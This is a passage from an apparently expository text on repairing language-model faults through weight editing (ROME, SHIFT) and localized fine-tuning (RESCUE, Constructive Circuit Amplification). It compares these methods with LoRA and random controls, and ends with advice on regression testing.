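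This measurement has the same noise as gradient-based attribution, so the developer should average it over many examples and compare the result with that for unrelated tasks. It also covers only one point in training. Two tasks may conflict early and stop conflicting once the model has learned to tell them apart, so the developer should repeat the measurement at several checkpoints. Even a real conflict may be too weak to have caused the mistake.

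Retraining is therefore still the best confirmation. Testing both changes to the data, separately and together, takes four training runs including the unchanged one, or twelve if each is run three times to allow for chance. Twelve full runs of a large model would cost too much, so the developer has to restart from a checkpoint saved just before the fault appeared or use a smaller model.

A smaller model is a useful substitute only if it makes the same mistake for the same reason. It might multiply too early because it can't keep track of nested brackets at all, in which case neither change would help. It also has fewer weights for its tasks to share, so the tasks may interfere with each other in ways they wouldn't in the large model. The developer should first check that the small model can learn to handle nested brackets when she trains it on little else.

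## Repairing a model by editing its weights directly

To edit a model directly, a developer computes a change to one part of its weights and saves the result. The change applies to every later run, including runs on prompts she never considered. Zhao and colleagues' change to a multiplication feature, by contrast, lasted for only one run.

### From a feature to a repair

An attribution graph doesn't identify the weights to change, because its features belong to the transcoders. If the developer deletes the multiplication feature from a transcoder, she changes only the replacement model, and the original model still multiplies too early. No row or column of the original MLP's weights corresponds to the feature. Many weights contribute to the same effect, and each also affects other computations.

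She could permanently replace the MLP with the transcoder, but the transcoder's reconstruction errors would affect every answer. Or she could keep the original MLP and subtract the unwanted feature's contribution whenever the feature is active. If each feature has its own threshold, this takes little computation, because the software needs only that feature's encoder and decoder vectors. But it is still an intervention that the software has to repeat for every token.

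In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) corrected a biased classifier by switching off features, a method they call SHIFT. It starts from a graph of sparse-autoencoder features, which resembles an attribution graph but averages effects over many examples instead of describing a single prompt.

The classifier used Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could classify the training examples correctly by gender alone. The researchers read passages on which each of the graph's 67 features was active and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession, including some that promote words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero, then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors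 and nurses.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then trained again on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about half the time, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the bias. Unlike a conventional correction, it needed no biographies of male nurses or female professors. Switching off neurons worked less well. Even when the researchers used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons, the classifier identified the profession only 75.5 per cent of the time.

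SHIFT repaired a diagnosed fault, but the case was unusually easy. The classifier's only task doesn't require gender, so the researchers could remove every gender feature they found, whereas a chatbot needs those features to use the right pronouns. Sparse autoencoders also don't capture all of the activations. In this case they missed between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance, and SHIFT leaves any gender information in that part untouched. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still uses SHIFT as an example of how a graph of features can guide a targeted intervention.

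### Rewriting a fact in an MLP

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, showed how to compute a permanent change to the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), replaces one fact with another, for example by making a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

Causal tracing is a procedure for finding where a model recalls facts. It runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times. The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" so that the model loses the answer. The third keeps the noise but restores one internal activation to its normal value. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that activation carries information about the answer. In tests on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the MLPs in the middle layers mattered most at the last token of the subject's name.

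An MLP has two tables of weights. The first, together with the non-linear function, turns the incoming vector into a new vector k. The second, W, turns k into the output Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store of keys and values, in which the key k identifies the subject and the value Wk holds what the model recalls about it.

The edit needs a new key and a new value. The key k\* is the average of k over several short texts that end with the subject's name. An optimisation procedure finds the value v\*, an output that would make the model answer "Paris" without otherwise changing its idea of what the Space Needle is. ROME then computes a new table Ŵ that returns v\* for k\* and changes the values of other keys as little as possible:

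Ŵ = W + Λ · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C records which keys occur often in ordinary text, so that the edit can avoid disturbing them. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia. The change to W is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row.

Suppose keys and values have two numbers each. The first number of a value favours "Paris" and the second favours "Seattle". Let W have rows (0, 1) and (1, 2). The Space Needle's key is (1, 1), so its value is (1, 3), and the model answers "Seattle". The developer wants the value to be (3, 1) instead.

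Suppose also that the text sample contains the key of a famous Seattle landmark, (1, 0), four times and the key of an obscure one, (0, 1), once. C then has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), and C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1). The value has to change by (2, −2). Dividing that by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*, which is 1.25, gives Λ = (1.6, −1.6). The edit adds a matrix with the rows (0.4, 1.6) and (−0.4, −1.6) to W, so Ŵ has the rows (0.4, 2.6) and (0.6, 0.4).

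| Subject | Key | Value before | Value after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | Paris |
| Famous landmark | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | Seattle |
| Obscure landmark | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (2.6, 0.4) | Paris |

The edit works, but it also moves the obscure landmark to Paris. Without C, the famous landmark would have moved too. The damage should be smaller in a real model, where keys have thousands of numbers and usually overlap less. But an edit still changes the value of almost any key that overlaps with C⁻¹k\*.

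Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After all or nearly all of the edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one, and this held for 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, where the answers should not have changed, the model rated the right answer as more probable 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. In one example, they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine, but it did not describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in medicine.

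The developer could in principle use the same formula to remove the contribution of a feature found in a graph, taking k\* from the token where the model went wrong and setting v\* to the current output minus that contribution. Meng and colleagues did not test such edits, and they say they did not study logical or numerical knowledge. The multiplication mistake also has no obvious key, because it can occur with any numbers, and a key that covered all of them might also match expressions in which the model should multiply first.

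### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

ROME seems to support VentureBeat's proposal, since the researchers first located the fact and then edited that location. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact helped with editing it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already got right. For each fact, they measured the causal-tracing effect at various layers, used ROME at each of those layers to insert a false answer, and compared the results.

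Edits generally worked no better where tracing found more information about the fact. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts with a strong effect there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. A developer would do better to use the same layer every time than to trace each fact.

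One weakness of this test is that ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored the edits on rephrased prompts and on similar subjects. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, where knowing the fact's location should be especially useful. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation.

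Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers, since each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose layer 16 adds 3 units in favour of "Seattle" and the developer edits layer 6 to add 8 units in favour of "Paris". The model answers "Paris", although layer 16 still supplies the old fact. Tracing finds where the model normally gets the information, but an edit can succeed wherever it can add a strong enough signal. They leave this explanation to future work, and note that it is puzzling because later layers depend on suitable input from earlier ones.

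This result concerns causal tracing of short factual statements, so it isn't a direct test of attribution graphs, which identify particular features and the paths between them. But an edit can override the original information no matter how precisely the developer has located it, so a successful edit is weak evidence that she has found the root cause.

### Removing the source instead of overriding it

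If an edit only overrides a fact, the old answer may return when somebody asks for it in another way. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that this is why it matters where an edit is made. In agreement with Hase and colleagues, they found that edits often did no better than updating the whole model when the locations were chosen by methods that measure only a component's effect on the output.

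They instead looked for the layers where the model first retrieves a fact. For example, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer and selected the MLPs where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. Components that strongly affect the output may only convert the retrieved fact into an answer, so changing them could leave the fact in place.

The researchers edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to associate 16 or 64 athletes with the wrong sports. They did this by training only the chosen components further, rather than computing an edit as ROME does, and they trained about the same number of weights at most of the locations they compared. When they then changed the format from sentence completion to multiple choice, edits to the retrieval layers carried over better than the alternatives by more than 40 percentage points.

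They also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes to see whether the models would recover the original sports of the other half. Models edited using causal tracing recovered as much as 63 per cent of the original answers, compared with about 20 per cent for models edited in the retrieval layers. Probes could still decode the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited by output-based methods.

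These results partly answer Hase and colleagues. An edit's location barely predicted whether it worked on the original prompt, but the right kind of location made the edit more durable. This advantage was smaller when the researchers changed the sport of every athlete in one discipline, because most locations then worked about equally well. The researchers also identified the retrieval layers through manual analysis and tested only facts.

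The results suggest that a developer with an attribution graph would do better to target features that retrieve or compute the wrong information than late features that turn it into words. The multiplication feature in Llama's last layer is one of these late features. People also use ROME without first locating where to edit. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to models' moral judgements, applied ROME at a software library's default layer instead of using causal tracing to choose one.

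### How well edits hold up

The near-perfect scores in early editing research came partly from lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct models' wrong answers to questions. On Llama 2 7B, an average of 38.5 per cent of the edits succeeded, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier evaluations.

Earlier tests of edited models supplied the correct answer's tokens one at a time as the model answered, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues let the models write freely and had another language model judge the result. The older tests would have accepted one edited model's answer that correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics but then kept repeating his name. They would also have accepted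 another model's answer that gave the right date for April Fools' Day but added that it ended at noon on 2 April.

The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. The first two columns of results are for single edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model. The last two are for one model after 1,000 edits in a row. FT-M fine-tunes the model on the new answer, and MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and many facts. GRACE and WISE store the edits in added modules and leave the original weights unchanged.

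| Method | Correct on the edited question | Correct when rephrased | Edited questions correct after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 56.0% | 57.6% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 69.1% | 57.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 64.9% | 56.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 1.8% | 10.3% | 2.2% | 100% |
| WISE | 12.1% | 13.8% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

ROME's single edits were the most successful on this model, but they failed on nearly a third of the original questions and 43 per cent of the rephrased ones. On Llama 2 7B, FT-M did slightly better than ROME on the original questions and considerably better on the rephrased ones. Methods based on locating facts therefore had no consistent advantage over a simple form of fine-tuning.

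Single edits did little damage to unrelated answers. Repeated edits ruined the model with every method except GRACE, which preserved the model but corrected almost nothing. The decline can begin well before 1,000 edits. When Yang and colleagues applied MEMIT to 100 questions in five batches of 20, the first batch's corrections deteriorated sharply as they added later batches. Making all the edits at once helped MEMIT, but no combination of method and batch size they tried reached 30 per cent on 1,000 edits. A team that finds faults one by one can combine its repairs this way only if it keeps the original model and recomputes every edit each time.

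Yang and colleagues did not test whether the models could reason from the new facts. According to the LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome?*, after a ROME edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, a model placed the tower across from St Peter's Basilica. This suggests that a model can apply an edit to some related facts, but the post also describes many limitations and calls ROME more "finicky" than one might think. Meng and colleagues report that ROME works in only one direction. Changing a model's answers about the Space Needle does not change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, so changing the second answer requires another edit.

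Regression tests for an edit should therefore cover rephrased questions, the reverse of the edited fact, and similar subjects, and they should have the model write complete answers. They should also include the tests for all earlier repairs, since a new edit may undo those repairs.

### A decimal comparison and the limits of the graph

ROME changes MLPs, but a fault may lie in attention. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied why Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes claims that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The model made this mistake when the question came between "Q:" and "A:", but answered correctly when the prompt contained the same question followed by "Answer:".

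Sandoval ran the model on both versions and copied the attention of layer 10 from the successful run into the failing one, which made the model give the right answer. Copying it the other way made the successful version fail. The layer has 32 attention heads, and the paper reports that any eight of the 16 even-numbered ones were enough for the repair, while seven were too few and the odd-numbered heads never worked.

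The test covered only five pairs of numbers, and just two of them, 9.8 with 9.11 and 10.9 with 10.11, produced the mistake in the question-and-answer format. The method corrected the first and failed on the second. The paper reports success on 80 per cent of the pairs, apparently by counting the three that needed no repair. It also reports success in 1,000 out of 1,000 trials, but these repeated the same prompt with the randomness turned off, so they amount to little more than one observation.

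The division between even and odd heads is surprising because a head's number is only a label. A layer adds up its heads' contributions, so their order does not matter. There is no obvious reason why training would give even-numbered heads a special role, so the finding needs replication on other questions and models.

NYU Tandon's announcement, *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, claims a 60 per cent improvement in accuracy. In the paper, 60 per cent is the share of the attention pattern that Sandoval had to replace for the repair to work. The announcement also claims that the repair does not affect overall performance, but the paper reports no test of the repaired model on other tasks.

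The repair also leaves the weights unchanged. It requires a second run on a prompt that already produces the right answer, and anyone with such a prompt could use that prompt instead. A permanent repair would have to change how layer 10 computes its attention so that both formats lead to the same result.

Researchers at Transluce had explained the same mistake differently. According to Sandoval, they found that neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses were active on the numbers, and that suppressing those neurons reduced the error rate by 21 per cent. Both explanations could be partly right, since the format might affect how strongly those associations influence the answer. An attribution graph could show the associations if they passed through MLP features. But the graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it would not show why the two formats made layer 10 attend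 to different parts of the prompt, which is the cause Sandoval proposes.

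## Repairing a model by fine-tuning only the located parts

To use ROME, a developer has to specify which key should return which value, and the multiplication mistake offers no obvious key. Fine-tuning asks less of her. She supplies examples of the right behaviour, and training works out how to change the weights. If she has located the parts of the model behind the fault, she can train only those and freeze the rest:

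W ← W − η · (M ⊙ G)

Here W is a table of weights, G is the gradient of the loss on her examples, and η is the step size. M has a 1 for every weight in a located part and a 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means that M and G are multiplied entry by entry, so weights with a 0 in M don't change. Freezing those weights is meant to preserve everything else the model can do.

Developers rarely retrain a language model from scratch to correct one fault, although VentureBeat presented targeted repair as a way to avoid doing so. They already fine-tune, often on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix, trains two thin matrices, and adds their product to the frozen one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and it doesn't require locating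 the fault first. Locating the fault is worthwhile only if the resulting repair works better than these methods or does less damage.

### Training the parts that favour the right answer

In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to improve four open models on GSM-Symbolic, a set of 100 school mathematics problems, each with 50 versions that use different names and numbers.

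They first look for the token at which a solution goes wrong. For each problem, they collect a right and a wrong solution from the same model. They give the model longer and longer beginnings of the wrong solution and let it finish each one. The pivotal token is the first one after which the model gets the wrong answer. In a problem about 67 pupils, the model had written "6 girls were absent, but". It reached the right answer if the next word was "the", but the wrong one if it was "no". If the model normally fails, they instead search the right solution for the first token after which it gets the right answer. A method that needs less compute takes the first token at which the two solutions differ. In the pupil problem, that token was a full stop instead of a comma, which didn't affect the answer.

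Next they look for the parts that favour the right token. Every MLP neuron and every part of an attention head gets a mask value m between 0 and 1, which changes its output from h to (1 + m)h, so a fully selected part counts double. With the weights frozen, they adjust the mask values to minimise

−(ℓ_right − ℓ_wrong) + λ Σ m

The first term rewards raising the right token's logit relative to the wrong token's, and the second keeps the selection small. Fine-tuning then updates only the selected parts, for 50 steps, to increase the same logit difference.

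The table shows accuracy on held-out versions of the problems. The selected parts made up 0.17 to 1.59 per cent of the components.

| Model | Original | Selected parts trained | All parts trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% |

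Training all parts on the same pairs of tokens raised accuracy by an average of 7.5 points, compared with 7.2 for training only the selected parts, so finding the responsible parts added nothing measurable to accuracy. Finding the right token did help, since training all parts gained only 4.8 points on average when the tokens were chosen with the method that needs less compute.

Freezing the other parts did little to prevent side effects either. When the researchers used the better method of choosing tokens, no score on four general tests fell by more than 0.6 points, whether they trained only the selected parts or the whole model. With the other method, freezing helped in one case, where Gemma 2 9B lost 0.4 points on a trivia test instead of 4.

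LoRA performed best on two of the four models. It was trained on the ordinary training problems rather than the pairs of tokens, so this comparison mixes the effect of the method with that of the data. LoRA was very sensitive to its settings. On Gemma 2 9B, the best learning rate raised accuracy to 85.0 per cent, but the next higher one gave only 66.8 per cent. Almost any method could look good beside a LoRA run with carelessly chosen settings. The test problems were also new versions of problems in the training set, so none of these gains shows that a model learned to solve new kinds of problem.

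### Training the parts whose removal corrects the answer

*RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) searches for the parts of a model that do harm. Each part is one row of an MLP weight matrix, which computes one number in that matrix's output. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has about a million of these rows. The method does not cover attention.

The researchers ran each model on training questions from GSM8K and kept the right answers as examples of behaviour to preserve. For each wrong answer, they had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write a corrected version with as few changes as possible. They then froze the weights and learned a mask that either keeps or silences each row. The first stage mainly minimises

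L_corrected + λ · L_preserved

so that silencing the chosen rows makes the corrected answers more likely without making the preserved ones less likely. The mask has to be exactly 0 or 1 when the model runs, but training needs to change it gradually. The software therefore rounds each mask value when it computes the model's output and ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient.

A corrected answer is a fixed text, however, and a model that writes freely may go wrong before it reaches the corrected passage. In the second stage, the masked model therefore writes four answers of its own to each question. Each gets a reward r for the correctness of its final answer and the quality of its reasoning, which another language model grades. The software compares each answer with the other three:

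A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

If two of the four answers get a reward of 1 and the other two get 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so A is +1 for the good answers and −1 for the bad ones. Training shifts the mask to make the good answers more likely. If all four get the same reward, A is zero, and the software relies more on the corrected text.

The third stage switches silenced rows back on in small groups and leaves each group on if the model still does about as well. The rows that remain silenced form the circuit. To repair the model, Liu and colleagues restore all the rows and fine-tune only the ones in the circuit on the corrected answers.

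Training 1.49 per cent of the rows in Qwen3 8B and 1.40 per cent in Llama repaired a mixture of GSM8K failures. The table compares these results with those from LoRA and from a version of the method that skips the second and third stages.

| Model | Test | Original | LoRA | First stage only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | GSM8K | 80% | 88% | 87% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | Average of eight other tests | 66.6% | 66.8% | 65.0% | 66.6% |
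| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 73% | 50% | 73% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Average of eight other tests | 62.4% | 56.6% | 60.0% | 61.3% |

The full method did best on GSM8K in both models and damaged Llama less than LoRA did. But LoRA lowered Llama's score by 23 points on the task it was meant to improve, which suggests poor settings more than a limit of LoRA. The paper reports no comparison with full-parameter fine-tuning. The individual scores are all whole percentages and the averages match them exactly, so the researchers either rounded the scores before averaging them or used 100 questions per test. With 100 questions, the lead over LoRA on Qwen3 would be three questions, which could easily be chance.

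The paper's most striking figures are for the repair sets, the failures that the researchers set out to correct. Llama's accuracy on the mathematics set rose from 6 to 75.5 per cent, but three quarters of that set were training examples, so a model that memorised them and failed on everything else would score about 75 per cent. The medical results look even more like memorisation. After a repair on medical exam questions from MedMCQA, Llama's accuracy on the repair set rose from 0 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy on the public test stayed at 59 per cent. The medical failures may have had no shared fault to repair, since learning one medical fact rarely helps with another.

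Liu and colleagues also built ten sets of 100 questions, each containing variations on a single failure. Accuracy on these sets started between 0 and 36 per cent, and silencing between 0.26 and 0.74 per cent of the rows raised it to between 76 and 95 per cent. When they reworded the questions and silenced the same rows, Llama still gained 46 points on average, but Qwen3 gained only 15. On questions about keeping track of a changing quantity, silencing had raised Qwen3's accuracy from 1 to 91 per cent, but on the reworded versions it raised accuracy only from 17 to 25 per cent. The effect of silencing those rows depended heavily on the original wording, so they are a poor candidate for the root cause. Llama's rows for questions about percentage risk are a better candidate, because silencing them raised accuracy on reworded questions from 26 to 92 per cent.

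Five repairs in a row went fairly well. The researchers located a new circuit before each one, and no earlier repair lost more than 8 points afterwards. The weight edits that Yang and colleagues tested deteriorated badly, but those tests involved as many as 1,000 edits. Llama's score on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, fell from 48 to 42 per cent over the five repairs.

### Would random parts do as well?

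For two failures in each model, Liu and colleagues made ten random selections of rows, each the same size as the located set. They put these through the same mask training, though it is unclear how much that training could change a random selection. Silencing the randomly selected rows gave average accuracies of 0 to 13.5 per cent, while silencing the located rows gave 90 to 95 per cent, which is good evidence that the located rows contribute to the failures.

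However, the repair uses fine-tuning, and they never fine-tuned the random rows. Silencing rows can correct a mistake only if those rows contain computations that already do harm. Fine-tuning can build a new computation, perhaps in any part of the network with enough weights. The located rows have plenty of weights. In Llama, they make up 1.40 per cent of the rows, which is about 14,700 rows with at least 60 million weights, whereas rank-16 LoRA applied to every attention and MLP matrix trains about 42 million parameters.

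*CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software library for finding and using circuits, compares fine-tuning located weights with fine-tuning random ones. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on 500 yes-or-no reading questions, training either the 30 per cent of weights that a circuit method ranked highest, a random 30 per cent, or all of them. Across 16 combinations of selection method and model, training the located weights led to scores 0.1 points lower on average than training the random ones.

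Both kinds of restriction protected the model's general ability. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was 11.05 before training. After training, it was 12.0 to 14.1 with located weights, 11.7 to 13.9 with random ones, and 14.2 to 22.0 when all weights could change. The benefit came from freezing 70 per cent of the weights, and it made no difference which 70 per cent. The researchers used one random seed per experiment, but *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) had already found that training a small random set of weights could match full fine-tuning.

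Location seems to matter when very few weights are trained. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) compares ways of choosing a few thousand weights to train within a LoRA adapter. When training on examples, random choices needed five to ten times as many weights to match informed choices. With reinforcement learning, random choices failed at every size from 1,000 to 10,000 weights, while 1,000 well-chosen weights could match the whole adapter. Liu and colleagues train at least 60 million weights on examples, so this result gives little reason to expect that training their located rows would have an advantage.

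These studies used learned masks or estimates of how much each component affects the output, rather than attribution graphs, to choose what to train. A developer who starts from a graph would have to identify which weights affect the features in it. For example, she could calculate how strongly each row of the MLPs affects the activation of the premature multiplication feature, and train the rows with the largest effects. Nobody in these studies tried this, so the final step of the proposed debugger is untested even where the earlier steps work.

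### When training moves the mechanism

A developer locates the fault before training, but training changes the network. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Navigating by Old Maps* that the parts that matter before training may not be the ones that matter afterwards. If the improved model would use parts other than the located ones, freezing them gets in the way of the repair.

They tested this on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B by finding the circuit for a task repeatedly during fine-tuning. For each connection e between two components, they measured its effect I(e), which is how much the output changes when they replace what passes along that connection. The circuit distance is the total change in these effects:

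distance = Σ_e | I_after(e) − I_before(e) |

If one connection's effect falls from 3 to 1 and another's rises from 0 to 2, the distance is 4. The researchers rescale this distance for each task, so its absolute size means little, but it is useful for comparing parts of a model. On four tasks, attention changed two to three times as much as the MLPs. Circuits changed even for questions the model already answered perfectly.

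Some of this movement may be noise, because circuits found from two samples of the same task also differed, with rank correlations for attention between about 0.45 and 0.88. The paper doesn't report the distance for an unchanged model, which would show how much of the movement to discount.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained only 800 located components, roughly a fifth of the total, and compared this with training 800 random ones or the whole model. The training had to improve one task, such as arithmetic, while preserving performance on general science questions. Training either set of 800 worked better than full fine-tuning, but the located components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. When they varied the number of components from 500 to 4,000, arithmetic accuracy stayed between 71 and 76 per cent with located components and between 72 and 75 per cent with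 random ones.

They suggest that locating components has looked effective in other studies because those studies mostly dealt with facts, which models store largely in the MLPs, where circuits move less. To check this, they made a model forget biology and how to continue a repeated pattern, a skill that depends on attention. The model got 73.6 per cent of biology questions wrong after they trained the located components, compared with 71.6 per cent after they trained random ones. For repeated patterns, the figures were 95.5 and 95.2 per cent. The gap was larger for biology, as they predicted, but both gaps are small.

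Chen and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune the whole model, find the circuit in the result, then return to the original model and train only that circuit's components. On arithmetic, this worked better than their other ways of selecting components. As a practical method it is nearly circular, because the developer has to finish an ordinary fine-tuning run first. They therefore also suggest choosing components by their gradients, which indicate where training is about to change the model. On arithmetic, a gradient-based way of finding circuits reduced the distance from 1.55 to 1.27, but accuracy was 73 per cent instead of 74, so there is no sign yet that it repairs the model better.

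The method of Liu and colleagues avoids part of this objection. It trains only MLP rows, which should move less, and it finds a new circuit before each repair. But its main task is mathematical reasoning, which is closer to a skill than to a store of facts, and it freezes all of the attention weights, which may need to reorganise for such a skill. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the same rows still mattered after training. Fine-tuning their ten random selections would show whether the located rows make a better repair, even if the circuit changes.

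### Choosing examples instead of weights

A developer can also use a diagnosis to choose training examples. Suppose she has established that Llama multiplies before it has finished evaluating the brackets. She can write a program that generates thousands of expressions such as 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), each with a correct solution, and mixes in expressions such as 7 × 14 + 7, where multiplying first is right. She can then train the whole model on these examples, using LoRA or full fine-tuning, without having to work out which weights correspond to a feature.

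Results from Prakash and colleagues support this approach. Their pivotal tokens mark where each solution went wrong, and training on those tokens helped even when every part of the model could change.

*Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests the choice of examples and the choice of neurons separately. Before training, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct scored 54.8 per cent on a mathematics test. Training all the parameters on a selected 1 per cent of the examples raised the score to 85.8, compared with 86.4 when all the examples were used. A 31-point gain from so few examples probably has more to do with the form of the answers than with new mathematical ability. Restricting the training to selected neurons added 0.8 to 1.7 points. On dialogue summaries and biomedical instructions, training on the full data gave clearly better results than training on 1 per cent, but it could also do more damage to other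 abilities. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 79.8 to 69.1 per cent after training on all the biomedical examples, but only to 77.1 after training on 1 per cent of them.

As with weights, a fair test needs a random control. The developer should train one copy of the model on examples she chose by diagnosis and another on the same number chosen at random from all the arithmetic problems the model gets wrong. If the second copy improves just as much, the diagnosis did not help her choose better examples.

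### The cost compared with ordinary fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues' LoRA run on OLMo 2 7B made two passes over 1,222 problems. If each problem and its solution total 300 tokens, that is about 730,000 tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or 3 × 10¹⁶ in total, which an H100 can do in about two minutes. Training at all eight learning rates the researchers tried would take only about a quarter of an hour.

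Building an attribution graph takes far more compute if nobody has trained transcoders for the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training them for Gemma 2 2B would take 210 H100-hours, enough for several thousand such LoRA runs. This training is unnecessary when transcoders already exist. *CodeCircuit* (2026) describes building graphs for that model on a single GPU with public transcoders, though the researchers skipped prompts longer than 550 characters. Reading each graph still takes a person about two hours.

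Other ways of locating a circuit take much less compute. The methods in *CircuitKIT* took 1 to 2.5 minutes on Llama 3.2 1B. The mask training of Liu and colleagues takes an intermediate amount of compute. For a set with 80 training examples, its second stage alone generates 1,920 answers and has another model grade each one.

Freezing most of the weights makes up for little of this extra work. It saves memory because the software doesn't store gradients and other training records for the frozen weights, but LoRA does the same. The computer still runs the whole model forwards and sends gradients back through most of it.

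For a single fault, a developer should therefore try ordinary fine-tuning first. Locating the fault makes more sense if fine-tuning keeps failing or causes damage elsewhere, or if a team has many faults to investigate in a model that already has transcoders. It can also be worth the effort if it shows that the fault lies in the data or in a tool, in which case fine-tuning would have been a mistake.

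### Regression tests for a repair

A repaired model should pass several kinds of test, which the bracket mistake can illustrate.

| Test | Example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New failures of the same kind | Nested brackets that were not in the training data | Memorisation |
| Reworded failures | The same calculations as word problems | A repair tied to one format |
| Similar cases that already worked | 7 × 14 + 7 | Overcorrection |
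| Earlier repairs | The tests for every fault corrected before | Repairs that undo each other |
| Unrelated tasks | Facts, programming and other languages | Damage to other abilities |
| Refusals | Harmful requests that the model used to decline | Weaker safety training |

An average can hide serious damage to one task, so the developer should look at each task separately. When Liu and colleagues repaired Qwen3 with only the first stage of their method, its score on multi-step arithmetic fell from 98 to 77 per cent, but the average of the eight tests fell by just 1.6 points. Perplexity can also be misleading. In an experiment with *CircuitKIT*, the pruned model with the lowest perplexity kept only 57 per cent of its original accuracy on the task.

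Refusals need their own test because they may depend on much of the network. *CircuitKIT* reports that a model came to favour complying with harmful requests when everything was switched off except the parts identified as responsible for refusals.

If none of 300 previously correct answers breaks, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the repair breaks fewer than 1 per cent of similar answers. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, she needs about 3,000 answers with no failures. She should also repeat the training with several random seeds and run the same tests on a LoRA repair and on a repair of randomly chosen parts, because otherwise she can't tell whether locating the fault made any difference.

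She might also want to make a new attribution graph to check that the faulty mechanism has gone. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports that after an edit to a model's weights, the old transcoder described the model less well, and training it further on general text recovered very little. One edit changes so little on ordinary text that the transcoder had almost nothing to learn from it. The new graph may therefore be least reliable on the prompts that the repair affected. The developer could instead try the adapters that Hu and colleagues used to compare two versions of a model, but she would have to train them on prompts where the repair changes the model's behaviour.
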